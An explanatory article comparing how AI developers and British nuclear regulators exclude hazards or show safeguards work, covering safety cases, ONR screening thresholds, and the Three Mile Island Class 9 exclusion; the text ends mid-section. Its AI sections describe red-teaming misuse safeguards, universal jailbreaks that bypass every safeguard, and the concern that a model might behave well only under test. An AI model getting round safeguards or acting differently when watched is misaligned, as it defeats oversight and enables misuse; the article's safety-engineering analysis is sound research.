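# Excluding Hazards from AI Risk Assessments or Demonstrating that Safeguards Work

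## What it means to exclude a hazard and to show that a safeguard works

In a risk assessment, the people responsible for a dangerous activity work out in advance how it could cause harm. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases*, the assessor considers how likely a harmful event is and how severe the harm could be, and makes sure that suitable controls are in place. Nuclear operators have made such assessments for decades, and the companies that build the most capable AI models now make them too. Nobody can analyse everything that might go wrong. An assessor can exclude a hazard and give a reason, or include it and show that a safeguard will prevent or limit the harm.

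Suppose a developer wants to know whether its AI assistant could help a person with no training in biology make a dangerous pathogen. It tests the model before release and finds that the model's advice would not help such a person. It therefore judges the model too weak to pose this hazard, excludes the hazard from its assessment and builds no special safeguards against it. A year later, the same tests show that the developer's stronger new model would help, so the hazard has to stay in the assessment. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, adds classifiers (programs that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones) and bans suspicious accounts. It then has to show that these safeguards work.

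*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could show that its safeguards work. Threat specialists write a representative set of harmful requests. The developer then pays a red team to get round the safeguards and obtain useful answers to those requests. It records how long each member spends and how many requests that member gets through, and grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The developer can then compare the time needed to get round the safeguards with the time that amateurs would plausibly spend.

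### The basic terms

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a river beside a reactor or an AI model that can help someone make a weapon. A scenario is one chain of events by which a hazard leads to harm, and a single hazard usually has many. For example, the river could rise and flood a basement, stopping the cooling pumps and causing the fuel to overheat.

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, stop or limit the harm. Its safety function is what it must achieve, stated so that someone can check whether it succeeded. For example, the safety function of a diesel pump might be to keep the fuel covered with water for three days without outside power. This distinction is standard in nuclear regulation. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has the operator identify the safety functions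 first and then choose measures to deliver them, so that an inspector can trace each requirement back to the hazard behind it. The same approach is useful for AI safeguards. If a classifier blocks 98% of harmful requests in a test, the developer can tell whether that is good enough only if it has stated what the classifier must achieve.

A common-cause failure is one event that defeats several safeguards at once. If two pumps each fail one time in a hundred and their failures are independent, both will fail together one time in ten thousand. But if both stand in the same basement, a single flood disables them both, and the second pump adds almost no protection. ONR's *External Hazards*, the regulator's guidance to inspectors, treats this as one of the two most important features of external hazards, since floods and earthquakes can affect a whole site, and often the region around it, at the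 same time. A similar problem for AI safeguards is the "universal jailbreak", which Clymer and colleagues define as an automatic or trivially easy way to rewrite any question so that the model answers as if it had no restrictions. Once one person finds and publishes such a jailbreak, any user can bypass the safeguards on any request.

A safety case sets out, step by step, the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for the most capable AI models and divided it into four parts: the scope within which the argument holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence. The paper's sample objective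 is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Under the safety case method, a system counts as unsafe until somebody has argued convincingly that it is safe.

### Frequency, failure and the size of the harm

The difference between excluding a scenario and guarding against it shows up in a simple relation:

**yearly frequency of harm = frequency of the challenge × probability that the safeguard fails when challenged**

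The challenge is the event that the safeguard is meant to handle. If a flood reaches a plant once in 100 years on average, and the emergency cooling fails in one flood out of 50, an accident will happen once in 5,000 years on average. Multiplying that frequency by the harm an accident would cause gives the expected harm per year. For the AI assistant, the challenge is an attempt at misuse in which the model would give significant help without the safeguard.

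An assessor who excludes the flood is making a claim about how often it comes or how little damage it would do. That claim doesn't depend on pumps, and the site may not have any. An assessor who keeps the flood in accepts that it will come some day and makes a claim about the probability that the cooling will fail when it does. The first claim needs river records as evidence, while the second needs trials of the equipment under flood conditions. Where an operator has excluded a hazard and built nothing against it, the probability of failure is 1. If the exclusion turns out to be mistaken, harm will therefore occur as often as the hazard does.

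Clymer and colleagues use a fuller version of the relation for misuse. With an assistant on the market, the yearly risk is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts per year, *D* the expected damage from each success, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that people put into an attempt, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards work by shifting *p*. Suppose that an amateur needs 100 answers and would get ten a day from the unguarded model, which makes ten days. If getting round the safeguards for those 100 answers costs another thirty days, the chance of success that the unguarded model would have given after ten days arrives only after forty, and by then many people will have given up. From this the developer subtracts the risk with no assistant at all, because some people would try anyway, and what remains is the assistant's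 own contribution.

In this model, a safeguard delays attackers and has no single probability of failure. Its value depends on how patient attackers are, which is a guess. The paper describes this as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and most of the numbers would come from expert judgement.

### The grounds for an exclusion

The most secure reason to exclude a scenario is that it is physically impossible. For example, a tsunami cannot reach a site far inland and high above the sea. ONR's draft accepts physical impossibility as one way to deal with the worst releases of radioactive material. The evidence is a physical law or a fixed limit, and the argument depends entirely on understanding the process correctly. ONR tells its inspectors that when an argument uses a physical limit instead of statistics, its robustness is crucial, and it must account for forecasts of how the process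 will change.

More often the operator argues that the scenario is possible but too rare to include. This argument requires data. ONR expects the operator to characterise a hazard before screening it out, for example with a curve that relates the severity of floods to their frequency, and warns that screening can be a major part of the whole analysis. The regulator sets numerical cut-offs for screening, but for the most severe accidents its draft does not let operators exclude a sequence of events because of its frequency alone.

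An operator can also exclude a scenario by showing that even its worst case is too mild to matter. ONR gives the example of toxic gas from a tank farm near the plant. The capacity of the tanks probably limits the release, and if the reactor would stay safe even after the largest release, the operator can exclude the hazard. The calculation has to leave out the plant's safeguards. If the harm is mild only because a filter would catch most of the gas, the operator is relying on a safeguard and needs evidence that the filter works.

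AI developers rely on inability, the claim that the system cannot do what the scenario requires. Unlike physical impossibility, inability is an empirical finding about one model and may not hold for the next. According to Buhl and colleagues, the developer must show that the line between harmless and dangerous ability is in the right place and that the model falls below it. Users keep finding better prompts and tools for a model after its release, so the sample case leaves room for a year of such improvements and requires a new case once they use up that margin.

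Two further grounds for exclusion do not depend on how likely or how bad the harm is. One is that another law covers the scenario. ONR's draft counts terrorist attacks among the external hazards of a nuclear site but leaves their assessment to other legislation. The operator then has to name that legislation and check that there is no gap between the two assessments, since a scenario that each set of assessors believes to be the other's job will not be analysed. The other ground is that the scenario falls outside a definition. Buhl and colleagues confine their paper to catastrophic risks, for example the loss of tens of thousands of lives, so an accident that kills 500 people would fall outside its scope. To use this ground, an assessor only has to show that the definition does not cover the scenario. Justifying the definition is up to whoever wrote it, and excluding the accident does not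 change the risk to the 500 people.

### How small exclusions add up

Suppose that an operator excludes every scenario it expects less than once in a million years, and that its list has 500 distinct scenarios, each expected once in two million years. The operator would exclude all 500, and the plant might have no protection against any of them, even though together they amount to one expected accident every 4,000 years. This can happen without anyone making an error, because the operator tests each scenario separately while people living near the plant face the combined risk.

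The number of scenarios also depends on how finely the analyst divides them. An analyst can split "loss of cooling" by cause, such as a blocked intake, a burst pipe or a power cut in winter, until each scenario is unlikely enough to exclude. Under ONR's draft, operators may group events that the same measures protect against and add up their frequencies, but they should not subdivide similar events "to evade requirements for design basis safety measures", the protection that the plant must have against foreseeable faults.

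The same problem arises with ability. A developer might test a model on each step of making a pathogen and find that its help with each one is too slight to matter. That would not show that its help with all the steps together is slight. Arguments that safeguards work face a similar difficulty. Clymer and colleagues concede that where there are many routes to harm, it is hard to write a set of test requests that covers them all. They suggest testing on harms that are particularly easy to cause, in the hope that a user who cannot get the model to help with those will not manage the others.

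### Exclusions and omissions

An assessment may leave out a scenario because its makers considered and rejected it, or because nobody thought of it. Readers can't tell which unless the makers wrote down their reasons. In its draft, ONR therefore asks for a systematic process to identify hazards and a justification for each hazard or combination of hazards that the operator then screens out. A reviewer can challenge a written justification, but without one has to notice unaided that the scenario is missing.

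In 2025, AI developers were weak both at finding hazards systematically and at justifying the ones they excluded. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found that the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI (the policies by which they assess and limit severe risks) mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting as ways to find hazards, but described no systematic method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 25% on whether its exclusions were "clearly justified and documented". That company had named the outside parties who influenced its decision to leave some risks out, but had not explained why it left out chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, or AI research that models carry out on their own. In cases like this, a reader cannot tell whether the developer left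 the risks out deliberately or overlooked them.

### The inability argument and the safeguards argument

In AI, the two approaches have become two kinds of safety case. An inability argument is the claim that a model needs no safeguard against a given harm because it lacks the capability to cause it. A safeguards argument, which many writers call a control argument, is the claim that a capable model is safe enough because specified measures prevent or limit the harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) introduced the pair with the example of a robber who will not steal a diamond because he is an infant (inability) or because he is in jail (control). The paper has two more categories, one for a robber who could steal the diamond but would not, and one for relying on the word of a credible adviser. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the first pair to misuse,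 using an inability case while the model lacks the dangerous capability and a case based on mitigations once the model has it.

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rest on models' inability to cause serious harm, but only until models crossed the thresholds. They also thought the methods for supporting other arguments were immature. Their forecast about inability soon came true. In May 2025, as Clymer and colleagues record, Anthropic activated a stricter tier of safeguards for a new model, having said earlier that its next model would quite probably need them.

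In practice, the two arguments are rarely fully separate. The safeguards case that Clymer and colleagues construct first argues, based on experts' reading of capability tests, that the assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one named pathway. It then leaves skilled attackers and every other route out of the analysis. The case also relies on inability when it dismisses the worry that the model might behave well only while under test, partly because current models do not seem able to keep up such a pretence. Conversely, the sample inability case from Buhl and colleagues includes safeguards, since people can reach the model only through the developer's own interface and a monitoring system flags suspected violations. In the nuclear draft, ONR will also count a large release as "practically eliminated" if an operator cannot show that it is physically impossible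 but can show that safety measures make it extremely unlikely.

Nearly everyone uses both approaches, so the disagreement is mostly about whether developers must show that a model cannot give dangerous help, or only that they looked for such help and found none. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that AI safety cases too often do the latter. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the case. They want evidence from the whole life of a model, including changes to its training that limit dangerous knowledge.

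Unlike an aircraft, a language model has no specification. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that classical safety cases assume precise designs and hazards that analysts can list, while developers discover what an AI model can do only after they have trained it. Developers therefore have to test the finished model, and their safety case will rely on those tests more than an aircraft engineer would like. The lack of a specification explains why this evidence is weak, but does not make it stronger. Evidence for safeguards has the same weakness. A red team that fails to break in has looked and found nothing, just like testers who fail to find a dangerous ability, although the red team can at least report how many hours it tried.

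## How British nuclear regulation screens hazards

An operator needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to run a nuclear installation in Great Britain, and the licence requires it to produce an adequate safety case. ONR's inspectors judge the case using the Safety Assessment Principles, a numbered list of what they expect it to contain. The list covers both exclusions and safeguards. Most of the principles are guidance, not law, so an operator may argue its case differently if the result is equally safe.

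Inspectors still use the 2014 edition, with small revisions from 2020. ONR consulted on its successor from 27 July to 18 September 2026 (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026) and aims to publish the final version in December (ONR, *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026*, 2026). The draft follows much the same method as the 2014 edition, but some of the numbers differ. It also replaces the separate principles for individual hazards, such as earthquakes and aircraft crashes, with general ones (ONR consultation document, 2026).

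### The duty to reduce risk

The principles rest on a general duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to keep people safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually call this reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost and effort of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add. According to ONR's 2014 edition, the starting point is that the plant meets the normal standards of good engineering and operation. Risk calculations then help to find the remaining weaknesses.

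ONR also uses numerical thresholds to judge risk. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, a risk is tolerable if the operator has made it ALARP. In the draft, ONR calls the upper boundary the basic safety level and the lower one the regulatory focus level, and sets similar pairs of levels for radiation doses and accident frequencies. Inspectors should not press for improvements below the lower level if the operator's estimate of the risk is credible. The law still requires the operator to take reasonably practicable measures at every level of risk.

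### Identifying and screening

The operator first identifies every fault and hazard that could give someone a significant dose of radiation or let a significant quantity of radioactive material escape. The search covers human errors, broken equipment, fires and floods in every operating state, because a plant may have fewer working barriers during maintenance. Under the draft, a dose is significant if it is at least 0.5 millisieverts (mSv) for a person on the site or 0.1 mSv for a person outside it. People in Britain receive an average of between 2 and 3 mSv a year from natural and medical sources. The 2014 edition set lower thresholds, 0.1 mSv on the site and 0.01 mSv outside it, so more minor faults fall below the thresholds in the draft.

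The operator also has to look for combinations of hazards, which are easy to underestimate. If a plant has a severe earthquake once in 10,000 years and a pump room fire once in 100 years, and the two are independent, they will fall on the same day about once in 370 million years. The operator could reasonably ignore that combination. But if an earthquake breaks a fuel pipe and starts a fire one time in ten, the combination will happen once in 100,000 years. ONR warns in the draft that the first hazard may change the state of the plant and make the second more likely than usual.

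The operator then screens the hazards and combinations. Under principle EHA.2, it sorts them by their contribution to risk and should justify every exclusion. Under the 2014 edition, the operator may screen out a hazard if it would have no significant effect on plant safety, or if its frequency is below once in ten million years. EHA.2 contains no such cut-off, which gives the operator more freedom but makes each exclusion depend more on its justification.

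A hazard can be too rare for the design basis (the set of faults and hazards that the operator must show its safeguards can withstand) but too frequent to screen out. In the 2014 edition, ONR addresses aircraft crashes that fall between these two thresholds. The operator need not design the plant to the full standard against such a crash, but it should try to understand what the crash would do to the plant and minimise the damage.

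### Setting the design basis

For each remaining hazard, the operator estimates how often it will reach each level of severity. For example, floodwater at a site might rise 3 metres once in 100 years, 4 metres once in 1,000 years and 5 metres once in 10,000 years. If the operator sets the design basis at once in 10,000 years, its safeguards have to cope with a 5-metre flood, plus a margin for the uncertainty in the estimate. The estimate may draw on instrument readings, historical accounts and geological traces of older events. The operator also has to allow for climate change over the life of the plant and review the estimate periodically.

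The two editions compare as follows.

| Step | 2014 edition | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Screening a hazard out of the fault analysis | below 1 in 10 million a year, or no significant effect on safety | no number in the screening principle; the operator justifies each exclusion |
| Design basis for natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 a year, estimated conservatively | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, with appropriate conservatism |
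| Design basis for internal and man-made hazards | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Typical cut-off for a whole fault sequence | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

Natural hazards appear to have a less strict threshold than man-made ones, but ONR compensates by requiring a deliberately pessimistic estimate for natural hazards, because the data on the most extreme natural events are uncertain. For most other faults, the operator uses its best estimate.

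For hazards with no usable frequency, principle EHA.5 lets the operator define a maximum credible event instead. For a gas pipeline near the site, the operator might assume that the pipe breaks completely at full pressure, and design for that explosion without estimating how often it would happen. The operator has to justify the choice, and in the 2014 edition ONR asks for scientific evidence and a severity compatible with the usual frequency thresholds. The second condition is hard to check because operators use this method when they cannot work out a frequency.

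### What an operator may exclude

Principle DBA.2 lists the faults that an operator may leave out of its design basis analysis. In this part of the safety case, the operator tests its safeguards against each remaining fault under pessimistic assumptions. The operator may omit faults inside the plant and man-made hazards if it expects them less often than about once in 100,000 years. It may also omit natural events rarer than the design basis event, and faults that would cause only a limited radiation dose even if every safeguard failed.

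The fourth exclusion is for parts whose failure the plant could not tolerate. If a reactor's pressure vessel burst, for instance, the cooling systems might be unable to keep the fuel covered. An operator may discount such a failure if it can show that the part is extremely unlikely to break, with evidence covering the most demanding conditions in the safety case. The evidence has to be strong because no safeguard would protect the plant if the part failed. ONR calls this approach demanding and prefers designs that avoid it. It usually accepts the argument only for robust passive structures with well-understood physics, such as pressure vessels.

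An operator that takes a fault out of the design basis still has to show that the risk from it is ALARP. It can do this with good engineering practice or other analysis, including probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how often all the chains of failures would lead to an accident. For example, the plant may have no dedicated safeguard against a fault expected once in 200,000 years, but if raising an electrical cabinet by half a metre would remove most of the risk, the operator should raise it.

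### Showing that the safeguards work

ONR sets dose levels for the faults that stay in the design basis, and it allows smaller doses from faults that are likely to happen more often.

| Expected frequency of the initiating fault | Basic safety level on site | Basic safety level off site |
|---|---|---|
| more than 1 in 1,000 a year | 20 mSv | 1 mSv |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year | 200 mSv | 10 mSv |
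| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year | 500 mSv | 100 mSv |

The operator first calculates the dose a fault would cause with no safeguards working. If the dose exceeds the table's level for faults of that frequency, the fault needs a design basis analysis. The operator then repeats the calculation with its safeguards working and compares the new dose with the same table. The aim is for nobody to receive a significant dose and for at least one physical barrier to keep the radioactive material in. If the operator can't achieve this, it has to say so and justify the result.

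The second calculation uses strict assumptions. The operator must assume the worst single failure anywhere in the safeguards it relies on, including their power and water supplies. It must also assume that the fault occurs in the worst operating state the plant's rules allow, while the largest permitted amount of equipment is out for repair. For example, a plant might need one working pump to cool the fuel. If the rules let it run while one pump is being repaired, two pumps would not be enough, because the single failure could disable the other. The operator would have to install a third pump or forbid such repairs while the plant is running. If all three pumps took their power from one switchboard, the operator would have to assume that the switchboard failed and stopped them all.

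Analysts must ignore any help from equipment outside the safety system, such as a pump that would probably limit the release, and must assume that this equipment fails if its failure could make matters worse. An operator can rely on people to act only if they have enough time, clear information about the fault, written procedures and training. For power reactors, the most important safety functions should normally need no human action for about 30 minutes after a fault.

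How much evidence a safeguard needs depends on how much safety relies on it. The operator categorises each safety function by what would happen if it failed and how likely the plant is to need it. In ONR's scheme, functions that play a principal role in safety are Category A, and the main equipment that delivers them is Class 1. Equipment in the highest classes has to meet stricter engineering standards, normally ones written for the nuclear industry. The operator should generally ignore the number of backups when it assigns a category. Otherwise it could install three cooling systems, conclude that none matters much and build all three to a lower standard.

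The operator then has to show that each safeguard will work under accident conditions, including by a physical test where practical. Twenty years of reliable operation in a dry room is not evidence that a valve would open in hot steam. ONR also expects reliability claims to account for how new the equipment is and whether the experience with it comes from a comparable environment.

The operator also looks for cliff edges, where a small change in the assumptions leads to a disproportionately large increase in harm. A sea wall might keep a site dry in a 5-metre flood, but a 5.1-metre flood would pour over it and disable every pump. Such a plant passes the design basis test, but its safety depends on a very uncertain flood estimate being right to within 10 centimetres. The analysis should find the point where the plant would lose its safety functions and how much time the staff would then have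 to act.

A table called the fault schedule lists every initiating fault in the design basis, with its frequency, its potential consequences, the safeguards against it and the frequency that remains after accounting for those safeguards. An inspector can use the table to check which equipment is supposed to deal with each fault and to find faults without adequate protection. The schedule won't include any fault that the operator failed to identify, so the first step has to be systematic.

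### A worked example

In an invented example, a plant stores hot radioactive liquid in a tank. The operator expects the tank's cooling to fail 3 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, or about once in 3,300 years. With no safeguard, someone living nearby would receive 50 mSv. The off-site level is 10 mSv for faults with a frequency between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year, so this fault is too frequent and too harmful to leave out.

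The operator installs an emergency cooling system that fails once in 100 demands. The frequency of a cooling failure that this system does not stop is

3 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

This is still 30 times the typical cut-off of 10⁻⁷ (once in ten million years), so the operator has to consider the sequence in which both the normal and the emergency cooling fail. It adds a second safeguard, such as a separate water supply that works by gravity. If this also fails once in 100 demands, and independently of the first, the frequency falls to

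3 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 3 × 10⁻⁸ a year.

The remaining sequence, with both safeguards failing, is now below the cut-off and may leave the design basis analysis.

This result assumes that the two systems fail independently. If one in 20 emergency cooling failures had a cause, such as a maintenance error, that also disabled the gravity supply, both systems would fail about 6 times in 10,000 demands instead of once. The sequence would then have a frequency of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is back above the cut-off. ONR notes that the possibility of common-cause failure limits a system's reliability, however many backups it has. Adding a third identical system would do little to help, but adding one that used different equipment in a different building might.

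The example also shows why ONR does not rely on risk totals alone. For accidents that give someone off site between 10 and 100 mSv, the draft has a separate basic safety level of 10⁻² a year for the whole facility. Without safeguards, this fault would contribute only 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year, well within that level, but the design basis rules still require protection.

Principle DBA.3 includes a rule against subdividing similar events. Suppose a building holds five similar tanks, each expected to leak 4 × 10⁻⁶ times a year. Any leak would give a neighbour 300 mSv without safeguards, and the same filter protects against all five. Under the rule, the operator has to treat a leak from any tank as one fault, with a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year. That is above the threshold of 10⁻⁵, and the dose exceeds the 100 mSv level for that frequency band, so the fault stays in the design basis. Assessed separately,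 each leak would fall below the threshold and could be excluded. If the filter fails once in 100 demands, an unfiltered leak is still expected 2 × 10⁻⁷ times a year, so the operator also has to consider a second safeguard.

Faults are harder to add up when they have little in common, like the 500 rare scenarios in the previous section, because the operator could not treat them as one fault with one safeguard. If each could give someone off site more than 1,000 mSv, their total frequency of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year would exceed the basic safety level of 10⁻⁴ a year for accidents of that size. Only the probabilistic analysis would reveal this, and it may leave out rare faults if the results would not affect the design or operation of the plant. ONR also requires a justification for these exclusions, and a careful inspector would ask about their total frequency.

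Averaging over time can also make a risk look small. If a plant runs at 50 times its normal risk for one week, its total risk for the year only roughly doubles. In the draft, ONR tells inspectors that an operator should not justify such a week solely by its short duration or by averaging the risk over a longer period. The operator needs suitable controls for that week, including a way to recover if the work goes wrong.

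### Practical elimination

Principle KP.3 of ONR's draft requires more than a low frequency for the worst accidents. The operator must show that it has "practically eliminated" every accident sequence that could lead to a large or early release. A release is large if the authorities would need to protect people off site without any limit on the area or the duration, and early if it would happen before that protection could take effect.

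The operator can meet the requirement in two ways. The first is to show that the sequence is physically impossible. For example, damaged reactor fuel can produce hydrogen, and a hydrogen explosion could break open the containment building. If the designer can show that the metal in the core could never produce enough hydrogen to explode in a building of that size, the plant needs no safeguard against the explosion.

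If the operator cannot show this, it has to install safeguards that make the sequence extremely unlikely, and demonstrate this "with a high degree of confidence". KP.3 gives no figure for either phrase, but it requires both a very low calculated frequency and an engineering analysis of how the safeguards would perform. The safeguards have to cover the first four of the five layers of protection known as defence in depth, from preventing faults to controlling a severe accident. The fifth layer is the emergency response to a release, so an operator can't rely on evacuation to claim that it has eliminated an accident.

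The second way is a safeguards argument, although its conclusion sounds like an exclusion. A reader told only that the operator has "practically eliminated" a hydrogen explosion cannot tell whether the explosion is impossible or is prevented by equipment that needs regular testing. The difference matters if the plant changes, because a limit set by the amount of metal in the core holds until the core or the building changes, but a device that removes hydrogen can wear out.

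### How reliable the frequencies are

The cut-offs of once in 100,000 years and once in ten million years are far too low to check against one plant's records. If an event has a constant frequency and has not happened in *T* years of records, those records can only show, with 95% confidence, that it happens less than about 3/*T* times a year. A site with 150 years of records and no floods could therefore support a claim of less than about once in 50 years. Supporting a claim of less than once in 100,000 years would take about 300,000 years without a flood. Claims about rarer events than the records can support have to rely on models, geological evidence or experience at other sites, each of which adds assumptions.

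In the draft, ONR acknowledges the problem. It allows expert judgement where data are limited, if the operator justifies its basis, and discourages extrapolating beyond the range of the data. It also warns operators of the most hazardous plants that the fault analysis "may be incorrect or incomplete", that the real event may be worse than the one they analysed, and that a safeguard may fail in a way nobody predicted. A lower calculated frequency would not resolve these doubts, because the calculation itself may be wrong.

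ONR's answer is severe accident analysis, in which the operator assumes that things have gone badly wrong and works out how to limit the harm. Many different chains of events lead to the same few states, such as molten fuel or a loss of all power, so the operator can prepare for those states without predicting what caused them. The 2014 edition, which followed a review of lessons from the Fukushima accident, gives the example of some older plants where such analysis led to better emergency power supplies for a long failure of the national grid. ONR also allows inspectors to focus mainly on the hazard and give less weight to the calculated risk where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain.

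Others in Britain complain that the system demands too much proof. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a summary of a government taskforce's findings, describes an overly conservative culture driven by process. It recommends that the government, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. In *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, a government guide on applying the duty, industry representatives report that it can be hard to decide when they have enough evidence. The guide adds that excessive caution about one risk has sometimes increased another.

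These complaints concern where to set the thresholds and how much paperwork to require. Addressing them may change the thresholds, but it would not make rare frequencies any easier to estimate. In March 2026, the UK Government's official response to the taskforce, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), promised an independent expert panel on how regulators and industry interpret tolerable risk. ONR intends to update its risk framework once it has the panel's findings, and may revise the principles again after the 2026 edition.

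## Three Mile Island and Fukushima: accidents that had been excluded

Reactor fuel melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, in kinds of accidents that regulators had excluded as too improbable. American regulators had excluded them from the environmental reviews of new reactors. The Japanese exclusion went further and determined what the plant's designers had to prepare for.

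### The Class 9 exclusion

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects. In December 1971, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, proposed standard assumptions about accidents for these assessments. Harold Denton later reprinted the proposal in *Accident Considerations Under NEPA* for the heads of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing in 1975. The proposal sorted accidents into nine classes.

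| Class | Type of accident | In the environmental review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trivial incidents | left out, because the consequences are trivial |
| 2 and 3 | Small releases, and failures in the system that handles radioactive waste | assessed |
| 4 and 5 | Radioactive material escapes from the fuel into the cooling systems | assessed |
| 6 and 7 | Accidents during refuelling or the handling of spent fuel | assessed |
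| 8 | Accidents in the design basis, such as a broken coolant pipe | assessed |
| 9 | Successive failures more severe than the design basis, such as a core meltdown | left out, because the probability is very low |

The Atomic Energy Commission accepted that Class 9 accidents could have severe consequences. It argued that the probability was "so small that their environmental risk is extremely low", citing the plant's multiple barriers, quality control, testing and cautious design. The exclusion therefore depended on a claim that these safeguards work, but the applicant did not have to prove that claim in the review, and the proposal did not quantify the probability.

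The classes also implicitly assumed that a small leak would not damage the fuel. For a large pipe break in a pressurised water reactor, an applicant had to assume that 2% of certain radioactive substances in the core would escape into the coolant, but for a small break it assumed only the radioactivity that the coolant carries in normal operation.

Members of the public objected that the Commission had offered no analysis showing that Class 9 accidents were rare enough to ignore. According to Denton, neither the Atomic Energy Commission nor the NRC answered these comments or adopted the proposal as a final rule. Staff applied it to nearly every reactor anyway, and the accident section of each review took them about one day of work.

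Regulators did make exceptions. They decided to examine some Class 9 accidents for a proposed plant on a floating platform because a molten core could fall into the water below. They made this exception because of the consequences of a meltdown, and did not think one was more likely there than on land. In the general exclusion, they had set consequences aside once they judged the probability low.

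Courts also accepted the exclusion. On 26 December 1978, three months before fuel melted at Three Mile Island, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that the NRC had broken the law by ignoring the possibility of a major accident at a planned reactor in Florida. The court relied on earlier cases about Class 9 accidents, according to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *Hodder v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979).

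### What the Reactor Safety Study had suggested

By then the NRC had its own evidence on how a meltdown might happen. The Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, appeared in draft in 1974 and in final form in October 1975. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer, drew up event trees, which start with a fault, such as a leak, and branch at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of that sequence. The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, or about once every 200 years with 100 reactors running.

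The team also found that small leaks and routine disturbances, combined with equipment failures and human error, contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break designers had focused on. This is largely because small problems happen more often. Suppose that a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, a small leak occurs once in 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling fails in one case out of 100. Large breaks then lead to a meltdown once in a million years, and small leaks once in 100,000 years. Small leaks therefore cause ten times as many meltdowns, even though they drain the reactor more slowly and give the operators more time.

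The exclusion should have been reconsidered after this, but the study also gave the industry some reassurance. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the regulatory staff under Muntzing agreed with the team that the overall risk was very low, and lower than most other risks people face, although they thought the team had been optimistic about some consequences. Environmental reviews began to mention the study but kept the old conclusion.

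The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had raised concerns about Class 9 accidents by 1973. According to the NRC, the two agencies agreed to wait for Rasmussen's results before updating the standard assessment. In 1976 the EPA asked for a general study of accident risks, and after long discussions the NRC's staff repeated their 1973 promise to update the assumptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued in a filing to the NRC that the regulator had no technically defensible basis for its claim about probability, because the only arguably scientific support was Rasmussen's study, WASH-1400.

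That support was weaker than it looked. In September 1978, reviewers appointed by the NRC reported that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its accident probabilities, and that they could not tell whether those probabilities were too high or too low. The NRC accepted their findings on 18 January 1979, ten weeks before the accident.

### Three Mile Island and the withdrawal of the exclusion

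Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam, then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Coolant escaped for more than two hours.

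The emergency pumps started as designed. But the operators saw a high water level in the tank that regulates pressure, concluded that the system was too full, and cut the flow of emergency water. About half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had warned about this combination of a small leak and human error, which the 1971 assumptions treated as harmless to the fuel.

The containment building kept most of the radioactive material in. In April 1980, the NRC found that the accident was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the legal category for accidents with substantial radiation and damage off the site. The exclusion rested on the claim that such accidents posed little environmental risk because they were very improbable. A meltdown with a small release did not disprove that the risk was low, but Denton's staff wrote that accidents like this one "must now be considered credible".

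The staff considered four options: change nothing, move accidents like Three Mile Island into Class 8 and keep a smaller Class 9, drop the classes and assess each plant's risks, or write one general assessment for all plants. They rejected the second option because nobody could yet say where the new boundary of the design basis should be. They recommended dropping the classes, although they warned that this might raise questions about past decisions.

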